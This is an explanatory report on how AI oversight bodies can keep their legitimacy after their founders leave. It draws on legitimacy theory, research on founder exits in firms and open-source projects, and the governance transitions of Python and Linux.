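# Designing AI oversight institutions that stay trusted after their founders leave

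## What does it mean for an oversight body to outlast its founders?

An AI oversight institution is a body whose ongoing job is to check how people build or use artificial intelligence. Most are only a few years old and have short records, so outsiders who trust them are mostly trusting particular people, such as a well-known researcher who was the first chair, an official who secured the funding, or a few scientists whose word other scientists accept. Those people will eventually resign, die or be pushed out by colleagues. Everyone who relied on their word then has to decide whether to keep trusting the body.

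Four kinds of body oversee AI. Company boards and trusts sit inside the firms they check and hold legal powers over them. Anthropic, for example, gave outside trustees a say in who sits on its board. Government institutes, such as the one Britain set up in 2023, use public money and staff to test AI systems. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, examine models from outside, usually with the developer's cooperation. Standards committees write technical rules that companies and regulators later adopt, and many of their members work for the companies concerned. A trust may be able to replace a director, while an evaluator can often only publish its findings. Bodies with less power to compel depend more on other people accepting their judgment.

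### Two senses of legitimacy

That acceptance is usually called legitimacy, a word with two meanings. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish them in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, using the World Trade Organization as their example. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to rule, and in the descriptive sense if people widely believe it does. Critics of the WTO usually dispute whether it has that right, and already know that many people believe it does.

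From here on, this report uses "legitimacy" in its descriptive sense, to mean acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even by people who dislike a given decision. Buchanan and Keohane call reasons to comply with a rule "content-independent" when they apply whatever one thinks of that particular rule. A company that accepts an evaluator's findings only when it agrees with them has not accepted the evaluator's authority.

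The moral sense of legitimacy still matters, because people accept institutions for reasons, and those reasons can stop applying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a similar objection by the political theorist David Beetham, that a purely descriptive account ignores people's beliefs about what would justify an institution. It also sets out the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is justified when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow its directives than if they rely on their own judgment. For example, engineers might defer to a safety evaluator because its founder understands dangerous capabilities better than they do. If the founder leaves and the evaluator loses that understanding, Raz's justification weakens immediately, though the engineers may keep deferring for years out of habit.

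### Where acceptance comes from

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, classified authority by why people regard it as valid. Under legal authority, people obey a set of rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever holds a position made sacred by long custom. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because of that person's exceptional or exemplary qualities. Weber's examples of charismatic leaders include prophets and war heroes, but his definition depends only on how followers regard the leader. A scientist whose word settles, for other people, whether a model is safe therefore has some charisma in this technical sense. Weber expected real cases to mix the types. A new AI overseer typically has a legal charter but no tradition, so it also relies on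 personal trust.

Personal authority does not keep. Weber thought it existed in pure form only while a movement was starting up, after which it turned into tradition, or rules, or some of both. He called the process routinization. The motives behind it are fairly mundane: followers want the community to go on, and staff want a steady income and a secure place in society. The leader's disappearance forces the matter, because somebody has to come next. Weber listed six ways of settling who:

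- followers search for a person with the right signs, as in the choice of a new Dalai Lama;
- they use lots or oracles;
- the leader names a successor;
- the leader's staff name one, and the community recognises the choice;
- authority passes by inheritance;
- a ceremony confers authority on whoever takes the office.

When a founder picks the first trustees and those trustees pick their own successors, they use two methods from this list. Each method changes people's reason for obeying, which matters for trust. A named successor has authority because he was named, while a consecrated bishop has it because of his office. Someone who trusted the founder's own judgment may give little weight to either. Weber notes that Christians fought over authority based on office from the Donatists, an early movement condemned as heretical by the wider church, down to the Puritans, and that the Quaker "hireling"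 was a preacher whose authority came from his office.

Finding a successor is only the visible part of making an oversight body last. Weber considered the staff a more basic problem than succession. A lasting organisation needs entry requirements, defined posts and regular funding, since gifts cannot pay for permanent administration. A safety institute still has most of this work to do if it has found a capable second director but hires through the first one's friends and depends on a single donor's goodwill.

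An oversight body run by a board can still depend on one person. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to the English translation of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, remarks that even on a board of equals one member tends strongly to become the first among them. He cites the British prime minister's growing power over the cabinet as an example.

The American political scientist David Easton drew a different distinction, between specific and diffuse support. Specific support is approval of the current office-holders and what they do. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself and its principles. A citizen can, for example, loathe the government and remain loyal to democracy. Easton thought diffuse support was a "reservoir of goodwill" that sustains an institution through unpopular decisions, which is more or less what a departing founder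 hopes to leave behind.

The evidence for the reservoir is weaker than its fame suggests. Menzner and Schweizer (2026) tested Easton's picture in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, using a panel of German voters who answered the same questions in up to 29 survey waves between 2016 and 2024. Diffuse support was steadier, as Easton expected. But all eight measures, from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship, fitted a single underlying scale, so approving of the chancellor and trusting parliament looked like different degrees of one attitude. A change in almost any measure tended to predict later changes in the others in the same direction, whereas the theory predicted that specific support would move first. Past satisfaction also did little to soften the effect of later disappointment.

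German voters judging a long-established state are an imperfect stand-in for the engineers, officials and journalists whose opinions determine whether an AI evaluator succeeds. Still, a body with a short record presumably has less goodwill than a parliament does. Easton's distinction remains useful for asking what people are attached to. A founder would be unwise to assume that a run of good decisions will protect the body when a successor makes their first bad decision.

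Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who launched the Ethereum blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many independent computers), uses game theory to explain legitimacy. In a 2021 essay later collected in *Proof of Stake*, he defines it as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance", in which people go along with an outcome because they each expect everyone else to. He gives the example of driving on the right-hand side of the road. Nobody needs to prefer that side, but anyone who switches alone will regret it.

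On this account, an institution's legitimacy depends on whether people suspect that others have stopped going along with it, and one person's private doubt hardly matters. Buterin observes that legitimacy is often lost gradually and then suddenly. A founder's departure is the sort of public event that makes everyone wonder at the same time whether others will keep going along.

Buchanan and Keohane use the same example to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the rule of the road raises no question of legitimacy because hardly anyone cares which side people drive on. Questions of legitimacy arise when people need a common institution but disagree about which one. They then need moral reasons they can share, as well as guesses about what others will do. AI oversight looks much more like the second case, because companies, governments and campaigners all have views about how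 strict an overseer should be. Buchanan and Keohane add that support based on moral reasons may also last longer, since interests shift and threats lose their force.

Buterin lists several sources of legitimacy. One is brute force, which an AI evaluator does not have. The other five are more useful here:

- continuity: people accept today what they accepted yesterday;
- fairness: the arrangement strikes them as fair, of which credible neutrality (fairness that outsiders can see from a procedure's design) is one form;
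- process: the decision came out of a procedure they already accept;
- performance: the results satisfy them;
- participation: they had a hand in the choice.

A new overseer cannot have continuity or a record of performance on its first day. Its founders can design for the other three.

Buterin's list omits trust in a person, which is odd given his own role in Ethereum. In the introduction to *Proof of Stake*, the book's editor, Nathan Schneider, writes that Buterin became Ethereum's "benevolent dictator" less through any formal position than through the trust he inspired, and that his leadership has been hard to tell apart from Ethereum itself. Buterin says that no list of this kind can be complete, and Weber's charisma is the obvious addition to his.

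### Survival, purpose and trust

Saying that an institution outlasted its founders may mean that it still exists, that it still does what they created it to do, or that the people it affects still trust it. An institution can achieve one of these without the others.

The blockchain Steem shows that an institution can survive without keeping its users' trust. One company held about a fifth of Steem's tokens, which carried votes. According to Buterin, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company in early 2020, and users who distrusted him voted to formalise an old understanding that the company held its tokens for the common good and would not vote with them. Sun, helped by tokens held on exchanges, then won enough of the chain's delegates to control it outright. The users copied the ledger onto a new chain called Hive, left out the tokens used in the takeover, and persuaded many applications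 to join them. Steem continued under its new owner, without the old understanding or the trust of the people who had left.

An institution's purpose can outlast both the institution and its reputation. Governments lost confidence in the League of Nations during the 1930s and dissolved it in 1946, and the United Nations took over the task of keeping the peace.

An oversight body can also keep people's trust after it has stopped doing its job. Before the financial crisis of 2008, investors went on relying on triple-A credit ratings for mortgage securities after the ratings had stopped being a good guide to risk. For AI oversight, this is probably the worst of the three cases. Everybody knows when an overseer is defunct, but if a trusted overseer stops checking, it gives false assurance and nobody has a reason to look for a replacement.

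An oversight body can keep its purpose without keeping it fixed. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a legitimate global institution should be able to revise its goals in response to outside criticism. If an overseer openly amends its charter after debate, its purpose has changed, but people can judge the change. In mission drift, the charter stays the same while the work gradually moves away from it.

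Buterin also concludes from Steem that the company never really owned its tokens, because the community could stop it from abusing them. This applies only partly to AI, because a ledger is easy to copy, but people who lose faith in a leading AI company's board cannot copy its data centres and staff. People who stop trusting an AI overseer can ignore it, complain, or lobby for a new one, so formal control probably matters more in AI than it did on Steem.

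### What founders supply, and how they go

How much an institution loses when a founder goes depends on what the founder was actually doing. One person often does several jobs, and each needs its own replacement:

- Final decisions. Somebody has to end an argument. A voting rule can do this, or a chair with a casting vote, or a panel that hears appeals.
- Appointments. A founder chooses colleagues by personal judgment. Later on the body needs a rule about who chooses, and some test of who qualifies.
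- Money. Donors and ministers often give because they know the founder. An endowment, a fee or a line in a public budget can take over, each with its own strings attached.
- Expertise. Written methods and trained staff can replace some of it. The rest has to come from hiring people who are as good.
- Personal assurance. Outsiders believe the body is honest because the founder tells them so. The substitutes are evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, or a successor with a reputation of their own.

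Filling one gap left by a founder does not fill the others. An endowment can pay salaries, but it doesn't provide anyone to settle disputes. A brilliant successor may have no standing with funders. Personal assurance is the easiest gap to overlook because it doesn't appear in any charter or organisation chart. Schneider's description of Buterin suggests how much of it can build up around someone with little formal power.

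Founder exit is the end of a founder's working authority, and how it happens affects what onlookers conclude. A death comes without warning but implies no criticism of anyone. When a founder resigns in protest, the person outsiders trusted most is condemning the body. Removing a founder divides those who trusted the founder from those who trust the board. A planned handover lets the founder vouch for the successor, but the founder may never fully give up control. If staff still telephone a retired founder before every big decision, the founder has not exited in this sense. A founder can also lose authority while still in office. Weber thought this would probably happen to a charismatic leader who kept failing his followers, and gave the example of Chinese emperors who had to do public penance, and sometimes abdicate, after floods or droughts.

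Succession rules do not help when a founder stays but changes course, because no vacancy arises. Personal authority makes this worse. In Weber's account, a charismatic leader stands above precedent and can say, "It is written . . . , but I say unto you". People who trusted the founder more than the charter may follow, and the body then survives and keeps the public's trust but loses its purpose.

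Guarding against this takes rules that bind the founder in office. One example is a purpose clause that the founder cannot amend alone, which is a form of entrenchment (making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules). Another is a rule that gives a second body the power to refuse. Such rules are harder to obtain than rules for successors. Weber noticed this difference in the narrower case of entry requirements for a leader's staff, which a genuine charismatic leader can oppose but a successor chosen by the staff cannot. In practice, a founder usually has to agree to such limits early on, when few people can insist on them.

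## What usually happens to organisations when a founder leaves?

AI oversight bodies are too new for many to have lost their founders, so the evidence comes from studies of small companies, magazines and open-source software projects. Most of these studies found that losing a founder harms an organisation and that many organisations never recover. How far this applies to an AI oversight body depends on why the founders left and what the researchers measured.

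### When a founder dies

A company that loses its founder is often in trouble already, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the loss. Studying founders' deaths avoids much of this problem, because their timing usually has little to do with how the business is doing. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) did this for Norwegian start-ups, using yearly tax accounts for 16,127 companies that began between 1999 and 2007 with a majority owner and at least one employee. In 205 of these, the majority owner died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide matched each of the 205 with a similar company of the same age whose founder lived, and compared how the two fared before and after the death.

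Becker and Hvide found that a founder's death reduced the survival of Norwegian companies by about 25 percent and doubled their chance of bankruptcy. They had expected a dip and then a rebound, but after four or five years they saw no sign of a rebound. A smaller effect was plausible, because a founder's work might be mostly done early on. In their example, a restaurant's founder picks the street corner, the menu and the staff, after which somebody else could run it equally well.

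They later repeated the work with nearly 1,500 deaths, this time counting anyone who owned at least 10 percent of the company at the start. In the published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), small start-ups suffered mainly by closing. Larger ones mostly kept going, but their sales were about 60 percent lower on average.

Becker and Hvide found that a chief executive's death did much more damage when that person had founded the company, which suggests that a sudden change of leader doesn't explain all of the harm. In the earlier study, the harm was also greater in industries with highly educated founders and heavy research spending, and weaker once a company was more than seven years old. But according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the later data showed a major setback even at start-ups more than eight years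 old. AI overseers are mostly young and depend heavily on expertise, so they resemble the companies that suffered most.

Other studies are less bleak. *Ghosts of Managers Past* (Haveman, 1993) found that a change of manager raised the death rate of small organisations, but the effect faded with time. Becker and Hvide themselves cite a 1985 study of executive deaths at 53 listed American companies, which found that share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose when the executive was also the founder. Investors apparently thought that some founders of mature companies had stayed too long.

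Medeiros (2021) comes close to measuring outsiders' trust by studying lending to start-ups whose founders died. Using confidential records from Brazil's central bank, Medeiros found that a founder's death raised a start-up's probability of default by 7 percentage points. In an earlier draft, Medeiros reported that credit fell by 63 percent. Both effects came mainly from the deaths of founders who also managed the company. A bank's confidence that it will be repaid is a narrow kind of trust, and the rise in defaults suggests that the banks had good reason to be wary.

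### Which founders are hardest to replace?

Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, looked at which of a founder's jobs mattered most. They followed 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, year by year, until each closed for good or the period ended. A founding editor left in 256 cases and a founding publisher in 241. Editors chose the articles and set the tone, while publishers handled money and printing.

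After a founding editor left, a magazine's yearly risk of closing was roughly 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. The increase after a publisher left was smaller and may have been due to chance.

Haveman and Khaire also expected strong beliefs to make succession harder, since an equally fervent successor is difficult to find. They ranked types of magazine by how often words such as "fervour" and "doctrine" appeared in the opening statements of 120 magazines. Religious and social-reform magazines ranked as the most ideological, and medical and farming magazines were among the least. Ideological magazines lasted longer on the whole, but losing the founding editor hurt them more than it hurt other magazines, especially when the editor had also been the publisher. Backing from a church, college or learned society seemed to reduce the harm to ideological magazines, though the evidence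 is borderline.

These results call for some caution. The surviving records cover about 40 percent of the magazines ever published and often lack the editor's name. The paper scores ideology by type of magazine, so a mild religious magazine gets the same score as a fierce one. The main results table also labels the ideology scale in the opposite direction from the text, which would reverse the finding if the table were right. The table's label is probably a misprint, because magazines with higher scores were also more likely to be backed by a church or society.

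If the finding holds, an AI oversight body should worry most about losing whoever decides what counts as dangerous and how to test for it, because that person would be harder to replace than a finance director.

Successors can also do harm by changing how the organisation works. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They argue that hiring an outside chief executive destabilises a company, but that changing the founder's approach to employing people destabilises it more. Early staff also carry some of what the founder built. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found that employees who join in a start-up's first year are critical to its performance. An institution may therefore lose more if a new director drives out its early staff than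 it lost when the founder left.

### Software projects that lose their main developers

Open-source projects publish their working history, so researchers can see who did what and when they stopped. They usually measure a project's dependence on individual developers by its truck factor (or bus factor), the smallest number of developers who would have to quit or be hit by a truck before the project was in serious trouble.

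To calculate the truck factor, researchers first work out who knows each file. The method in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) gives a developer most credit for creating the file and some for each change they made to it, and accounts for changes by others. A file can have more than one expert. The program then removes the developer who is expert on the most files, counts the files left with no expert, and repeats until more than half have none, as described in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025). The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

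Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is an expert on six of them, Ben on three and Chen on two, with one file shared between Ana and Ben. If Ana leaves, five files have no expert, which is exactly half, so the project passes. If Ben leaves as well, eight have none, so the truck factor is two. If Ben had never learned the shared file, Ana's departure alone would have left six files without an expert, and the truck factor would have been one.

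*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measured the truck factor of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting open source code. It was one in 57 percent of them and two in another 25 percent. In 315 projects (16 percent), all the main developers had left at some point. Of these, 128 (41 percent) recovered by attracting new main developers, usually just one.

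Having several main developers did not always help. The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, had six main developers and some financial support from a nonprofit. All six had left by mid-2015, and activity dropped sharply.

A larger replication found that losses were more common and recovery less common. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, examined 36,464 projects, including many that were much less popular. Almost 90 percent had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those recovered. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two teams counted. Avelino and colleagues treated a developer as gone only if somebody was still changing the code a year after that developer's last contribution. A project that stopped on the day its only developer quit therefore did not count as a loss, which would make losses look rarer and recovery more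 common.

The two studies' results also conflict on project age. Surviving projects were younger than failed ones in the 2019 sample but older in the 2024 sample. Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had time to gather users who will rescue them, while Avelino and colleagues suggest that some older projects were simply finished. Whether a project becomes safer as it ages is still unclear.

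Work from 2026 mostly makes the software evidence look worse. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and uses a simpler measure, the number of people who account for half of a project's contributions. In 90 percent of projects, that number was one. Merging duplicate names belonging to the same developer raised the figure to 96 percent. Most of these are presumably small personal projects, unlike Python or Linux, but duplicate names in a list of contributors can also make larger projects look less dependent on one person than they are.

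A single count of recoveries also overstates how secure they are. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) studied 750 scientific software projects that had gone quiet and then revived. The most common outcome, at 32 percent, was a recovery followed by another decline. About one in nine apparent revivals was only automated activity or a single burst of work. The definition of abandonment also matters, since in the wider collection 18,030 projects counted as abandoned after one month of silence, but only 8,010 after three years.

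### Companies that a foundation owns

Some founders plan for their own absence by giving their company to a foundation. Schroeder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* describes the arrangement: a board runs the foundation under a charter and purpose that the founder wrote, and a public authority supervises it. The model is especially common in Denmark, where one such foundation owns the shipping company Maersk.

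In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30 percent chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10 percent for other companies.

Much of that gap may arise because founders typically hand over a company that is already mature, perhaps 30 years old, so businesses that failed young never joined the group. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked only at companies that had reached 30. By the age of 60, about 30 percent of those owned by foundations had gone, compared with 80 percent of the rest. This comparison is more persuasive, but founders may still choose a foundation because their company is stable and suits one. When the researchers compared foundations with family owners,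 allowing for size and profits, they found no clear difference in how often companies closed or were sold, so the benefit may come from having patient owners of either kind.

Nine industrial foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped fund the research, as Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 correction. The grants guaranteed the researchers' independence.

After a year of losses, foundation-owned companies parted with managers more readily than family businesses did. But a loss is an obvious signal, and boards may be slower to notice other problems. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* warns that freedom from short-term financial pressure can turn into inertia or drift, because no shareholders hold the board to account. An AI overseer with a secure endowment would face the same danger, and it would have no yearly profit figure to alert its board to problems.

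### Founders who do not let go

Nonprofit advisers use the term "founder's syndrome" for an organisation that cannot act without its founder's approval. Most of the evidence on it comes from advisers' experience and individual cases, and no study of nonprofits matches the Norwegian study in size or design.

The closest recent work is about companies. In *Leading After the Founder*, Hellauer, Kos and colleagues (2026) report that handovers from a founding chief executive fail significantly more often than other changes of leader. They draw on dozens of interviews and on their own clients to explain why founders stay influential afterwards. Organisations that hire advisers about a handover may be finding it unusually hard, so this work is better evidence of how handovers fail than of how often they do.

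A company founder can keep control openly by holding shares with extra votes. A nonprofit has no shares, so its founder is more likely to keep influence through board members they chose and donors who know them. That influence is harder to see and to end than control through shares.

In a survey of open-source developers, Avelino and colleagues heard from 33 people who had taken over projects after the original developers left. Five had struggled to get permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the people who could grant it had disappeared. When asked what had helped, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners, the most common answer. For an AI oversight institution, the equivalents of that permission include signing authority and the personal contacts through which it gets access to unreleased models. A founder should hand these over while still available to help.

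### Why the reason for leaving matters

Except in the studies of deaths, founders usually left for a reason, and that reason can distort the results through what researchers call selection effects. Exits will look more harmful than they are if boards push founders out when a company is failing, and will look harmless if founders tend to leave once things are running smoothly.

In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) found that among American start-ups with venture capital, those that replaced a founder did worse. They then used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict executives from joining rivals. These changes affect how easily a start-up can hire an outside executive, regardless of how well the start-up is doing. When Ewens and Marx looked only at replacements linked to these changes, they found that replacing a founder improved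 performance.

This is consistent with the Norwegian findings. Death removes a founder without warning, and often nobody is ready to take over. In the American cases, investors recruited executives to replace the founders. Together, the studies suggest that much of the harm comes from having no good replacement, and that a planned handover should do less damage than a death, though neither study tests a planned handover directly.

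Haveman and Khaire counted every kind of departure together, so selection could affect their findings on magazines as well. The software studies have the same weakness. *Invisible Labor* (2025) notes how little research there is on why long-serving contributors leave. Malviya Thakur and colleagues could not tell from the public record why half of the projects they studied had become inactive.

### What carries over to an overseer

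Nearly all these researchers measured survival or output, such as whether a company still had sales or programmers were still changing the code. Hardly any measured whether outsiders still trusted the organisation or whether it still served its original purpose. A religious magazine that dropped its creed and became a general magazine would count as a survivor. The Danish study comes nearest to measuring purpose, but only because keeping the company alive is usually one of the foundation's aims, whereas an AI overseer is set up to do more than survive.

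The sizes of these effects therefore do not transfer to overseers. An overseer may have no sales to lose, and one with a secure budget can keep publishing reports long after its judgment has declined. So survival figures for overseers would probably understate the harm a founder's exit does.

The way open-source projects find successors does not transfer well to AI evaluators either. In the survey by Avelino and colleagues, over half of the new developers stepped in because they used the software themselves. The main users of an AI evaluator's work include the companies it evaluates. These companies have people with the right skills and an interest in keeping the evaluator going, but relying on them for successors risks capture, in which the companies come to control the body meant to check them.

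The truck factor is easier to apply to an evaluator. The evaluator could list its tests, its agreements with developers and its main government contacts, write down who could handle each one tomorrow, and then cross out the person named most often. If more than half the items then have no name beside them, the evaluator has a truck factor of one. The exercise wouldn't capture outsiders' reliance on the founder's personal word, which may matter to them even when a colleague can do every task.

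## How did Python and Linux replace the authority of one person?

Python and Linux each developed under one programmer who made the final decisions. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, gave up that role in 2018 without naming a successor, and the other developers set up an elected council to replace him. Linus Torvalds still makes the final decisions on Linux, the core of the operating system on most web servers, but since January 2026 the project has had a written procedure for when he stops. Unlike most of the projects in the truck-factor studies, both had plenty of people who could keep the code working, but they lacked an agreed way to make final decisions without the founder.

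### How van Rossum came to resign

Users called van Rossum Python's "benevolent dictator for life", half as a joke. Anyone who wants a major change to the language writes a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP). Van Rossum ruled on each PEP himself or chose somebody else to do so. According to *An update on Python's governance* (Cannon, 2018), he set the feel of the language for the core developers, the volunteers trusted to change Python's code directly, and was their final appeal when they could not settle a disagreement. Such appeals were rare, and the project had not needed him day to day for a long time.

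PEP 572 proposed letting programmers name a value in the middle of an expression with the symbol `:=`. They could then measure a list, store its length and test whether it was too long, all in one line. According to The Register's *Python creator Guido van Rossum sys.exit()s as language overlord* (2018), some developers thought the proposal reflected van Rossum's opinions more than good practice. The argument filled several enormous threads on two mailing lists, as Edge (2018) recounts in *Python post-Guido*, and two polls went against the idea. Many people posted without having read the proposal. Van Rossum, who had become one of its three authors, accepted it anyway.

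Van Rossum resigned on 12 July 2018. In his email to the core developers, he wrote that he did not want to go through another fight like that one and find that "so many people despise my decisions". He would stay on as an ordinary developer and mentor, but he would not appoint a successor. He left the others to work out how to decide on PEPs and admit new core developers.

Several core developers wanted van Rossum to help settle how Python would be governed without him. Cannon's ideal was for people to propose systems of government and for van Rossum to pick one. Łukasz Langa would also have liked him to approve the final document. Van Rossum replied that he wanted to be "out of the decision loop". His refusal probably helped his successors, because if he had picked the system, people who lost an argument under it could have kept appealing to him.

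### Choosing a system before choosing people

Weber's list of succession methods covers ways to find a person. Python's developers first had to choose a form of government, and before that, a way to vote on it. Some of them settled on an initial voting method and a deadline at an in-person meeting. Others objected, including Nathaniel Smith, who called it an unhealthy precedent for a few people to settle disagreements by fiat. *Python gets a new governance model* (Edge, 2018) describes how the developers switched to a different method after a long public discussion.

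By November there were seven proposals. The official results, *Python governance vote (December 2018)*, give the score in each head-to-head contest. PEP 8016, the plan for an elected council, beat every rival:

| Proposal | Who would have the final say | PEP 8016's score against it |
|---|---|---|
| PEP 8012 | The community, with no central authority | 40–22 |
| PEP 8011 | Three leaders | 37–20 |
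| PEP 8015 | Largely self-governing teams, with a steering committee | 41–18 |
| PEP 8014 | The community, with few formal procedures | 50–9 |
| PEP 8010 | One technical leader, much as before | 44–15 |
| PEP 8013 | A council from outside the core developers | 55–6 |

The developers used a pairwise method named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Each voter ranks the options. For every pair of options, the counters check which one more voters preferred. An option that beats every other option wins the election.

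Suppose nine developers are choosing between a single leader, a council and an assembly of everyone:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leader | Council | Assembly |
| 3 | Assembly | Council | Leader |
| 2 | Council | Assembly | Leader |

Five of the nine prefer the council to the leader, and six prefer it to the assembly, so the council wins. If only first choices counted, the leader would win with four votes. Under instant-runoff voting, the method that Python's developers dropped, the council would be eliminated first because it has the fewest first choices. Its two supporters' votes would pass to the assembly, which would beat the leader by five to four. The same ballots give three different winners under three reasonable rules, which is a good reason to choose the rule before anyone votes.

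A pairwise vote can also produce a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The developers had agreed to vote again if that happened, but it didn't.

Edge reports that 62 of 94 eligible developers voted, though Cannon puts the electorate at 96. Cannon guessed that PEP 8016 won because it was most people's second or third choice. The published ballots partly support this, since PEP 8016 was the sole first choice on 18 of them, more than any rival, and the second or third choice on another 28. It won because most voters found it acceptable, which is close to what legitimacy means in practice.

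In *PEP 8016*, Smith and Stufft (2018) made "be boring" their first goal because they were not experts in governance and thought Python was a bad place to experiment. They copied much of the text from Django, a Python-based web project. The proposal for a council from outside the core developers, the closest option on the ballot to external oversight, came last of the seven.

### The rules of PEP 13

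The winning proposal became Python's constitution, *PEP 13* (Python core team, 2018). Its current version gives a five-member council broad authority, including the power to accept or reject PEPs, but members should use that authority as little as possible by seeking consensus and delegating decisions. Members with a conflict of interest must abstain, so a council member in van Rossum's position over PEP 572 would presumably have to sit out the vote.

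The core developers, now called the core team, elect a new council after each major release of Python, currently every year. There are no term limits. Voters give each candidate between zero and five stars. The two candidates with the most stars go to a runoff, and the one whom more voters scored higher wins the seat. The count then starts again for the next seat.

No more than two of the five members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the lowest-placed of the three drops out and the next candidate moves up. If a member's job change breaks the limit, somebody has to resign. Langa had pointed out in 2018 that a company could control a council of three by employing two of its members. With five seats and a limit of two, no employer can have a majority.

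The core team can also remove one councillor or all five between elections by a vote of no confidence. One member must call for the vote publicly, and another must second it within a week. Voting lasts two weeks, and the motion passes if two-thirds of those voting support it. The council can expel someone from the core team if at least four of its five members agree, but not while a no-confidence vote is under way, which prevents a threatened council from expelling its critics before they vote.

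Changing PEP 13 takes two-thirds of the votes cast by the core team, so the council cannot change it alone. But the council can veto new members of the core team, which gives it some influence over who its voters are. An AI company that copied these rules would need to examine that veto carefully, since an overseer's independence depends partly on who chooses its voters.

### How the council has fared

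Van Rossum stayed involved in Python. He was the first to start organising the council election, won a seat and served one term, then went back to being a contributor. The minutes in the Python Steering Council's *Steering Council Updates for September 2024* (2024) record him coming to the council's office hours to discuss his technical work and the project's problems. He was still on the voter roll in 2025, with one vote like everyone else.

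Van Rossum's exit from Python was gentle. Cannon wrote at the end of 2018 that he still considered Python van Rossum's language and that van Rossum was letting others run it on his behalf. Some of van Rossum's standing had also passed to other people. His tribute to Tim Peters, *In Memoriam* (2026), recalls that Peters, a co-author of PEP 572 who died in July 2026, often described his own patient answers to users as "channeling Guido". A project that loses its founder suddenly, or after a feud, would have less of the founder's standing to draw on.

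The hardest test so far came in 2024, when the Python Steering Council suspended a core developer for three months on the advice of a working group on conduct. The council's announcement, *Notification of a three-month ban from Python core development*, did not name the developer or give specific examples of the offending behaviour. Another core developer then moved a vote of no confidence in the whole council, arguing in *Calling for a Vote of No Confidence* that the secrecy left colleagues guessing and made people afraid to speak.

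Most of those who replied opposed the motion. Some said an election was only a few months off, and one argued that publicity would expose victims. Even people who disliked how the council had handled the case did not think it had acted in bad faith. Several councillors said they were badly placed to judge colleagues and would be glad to give up that task. The proposer withdrew the motion, looking forward to a rule change that would move enforcement elsewhere. The core team has since amended PEP 13, but it still lists enforcing the code of conduct among the council's powers.

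The episode counts in the council's favour because its critics used the rules to challenge it and its defenders answered by pointing to the next election. But it also shows that a body trusted on technical questions can lose some of that trust when it has to discipline its own members.

Python's Steering Council also has trouble finding candidates. The first election drew 17, but the election for the 2026 term drew six for five seats, and 74 of 106 eligible voters took part, according to *PEP 8107* (Durbin, 2025). Three of the winners were starting their sixth terms (*Steering Council results*). In *Why were there only six steering council nominations?*, developers mostly blamed the workload, and one thought that councillors realistically needed an employer willing to give them the time. No company can hold three seats, but people without a supportive employer may not stand at all, which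 somewhat weakens the limit on employers. One suggestion was two-year terms with about half the seats up for election each year.

The shortage eased in the latest election, which runs until 16 December 2026. Nine people are standing, only two of whom have served before (van Kemenade, 2026, *Steering Council election*). With five seats to fill, at least three will go to newcomers.

Cannon warned in 2018 that the vote replaced van Rossum as project leader but not as designer of the language. The council has since taken on a good deal of the design work too. In June, *An announcement from the Steering Council regarding the JIT project* (2026) set out the path the council wanted for an experimental compiler that developers had been building for several years. In September, members of the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, elected a separate council to oversee packaging,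 the system for sharing Python code. The foundation's *Inaugural Python Packaging Council Election* (2026) describes an electorate wider than the core team.

### Linux plans for a meeting

More than 100 maintainers each look after a part of Linux and collect changes to it. Torvalds then pulls their work into the main copy, from which everybody else's versions descend. Only this last step is centralised, and until 2026 the project had no formal plan for what would happen if he could no longer do it.

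Dan Williams, a maintainer who works at Intel, wrote the plan with Jonathan Corbet after senior maintainers met in Tokyo in 2025. Williams (2026) called it "a plan for a plan" in *Documentation* and named the file "conclave", the word for the gathering of cardinals that elects a pope. Rudra reports in *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?* that Torvalds himself signed the change that made the plan official.

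The procedure in the Linux kernel project's documentation starts when those who maintain the main copy become unwilling or unable to continue, or to manage a handover themselves. It then runs as follows:

1. The organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, the annual meeting of senior developers, takes charge. The backup is the chair of the Technical Advisory Board at the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the project.
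2. Within 72 hours, the organiser opens a discussion with everyone invited to that summit, and arranges a meeting between them and the board as soon as possible. If the last summit was more than 15 months ago, the board decides whom to invite.
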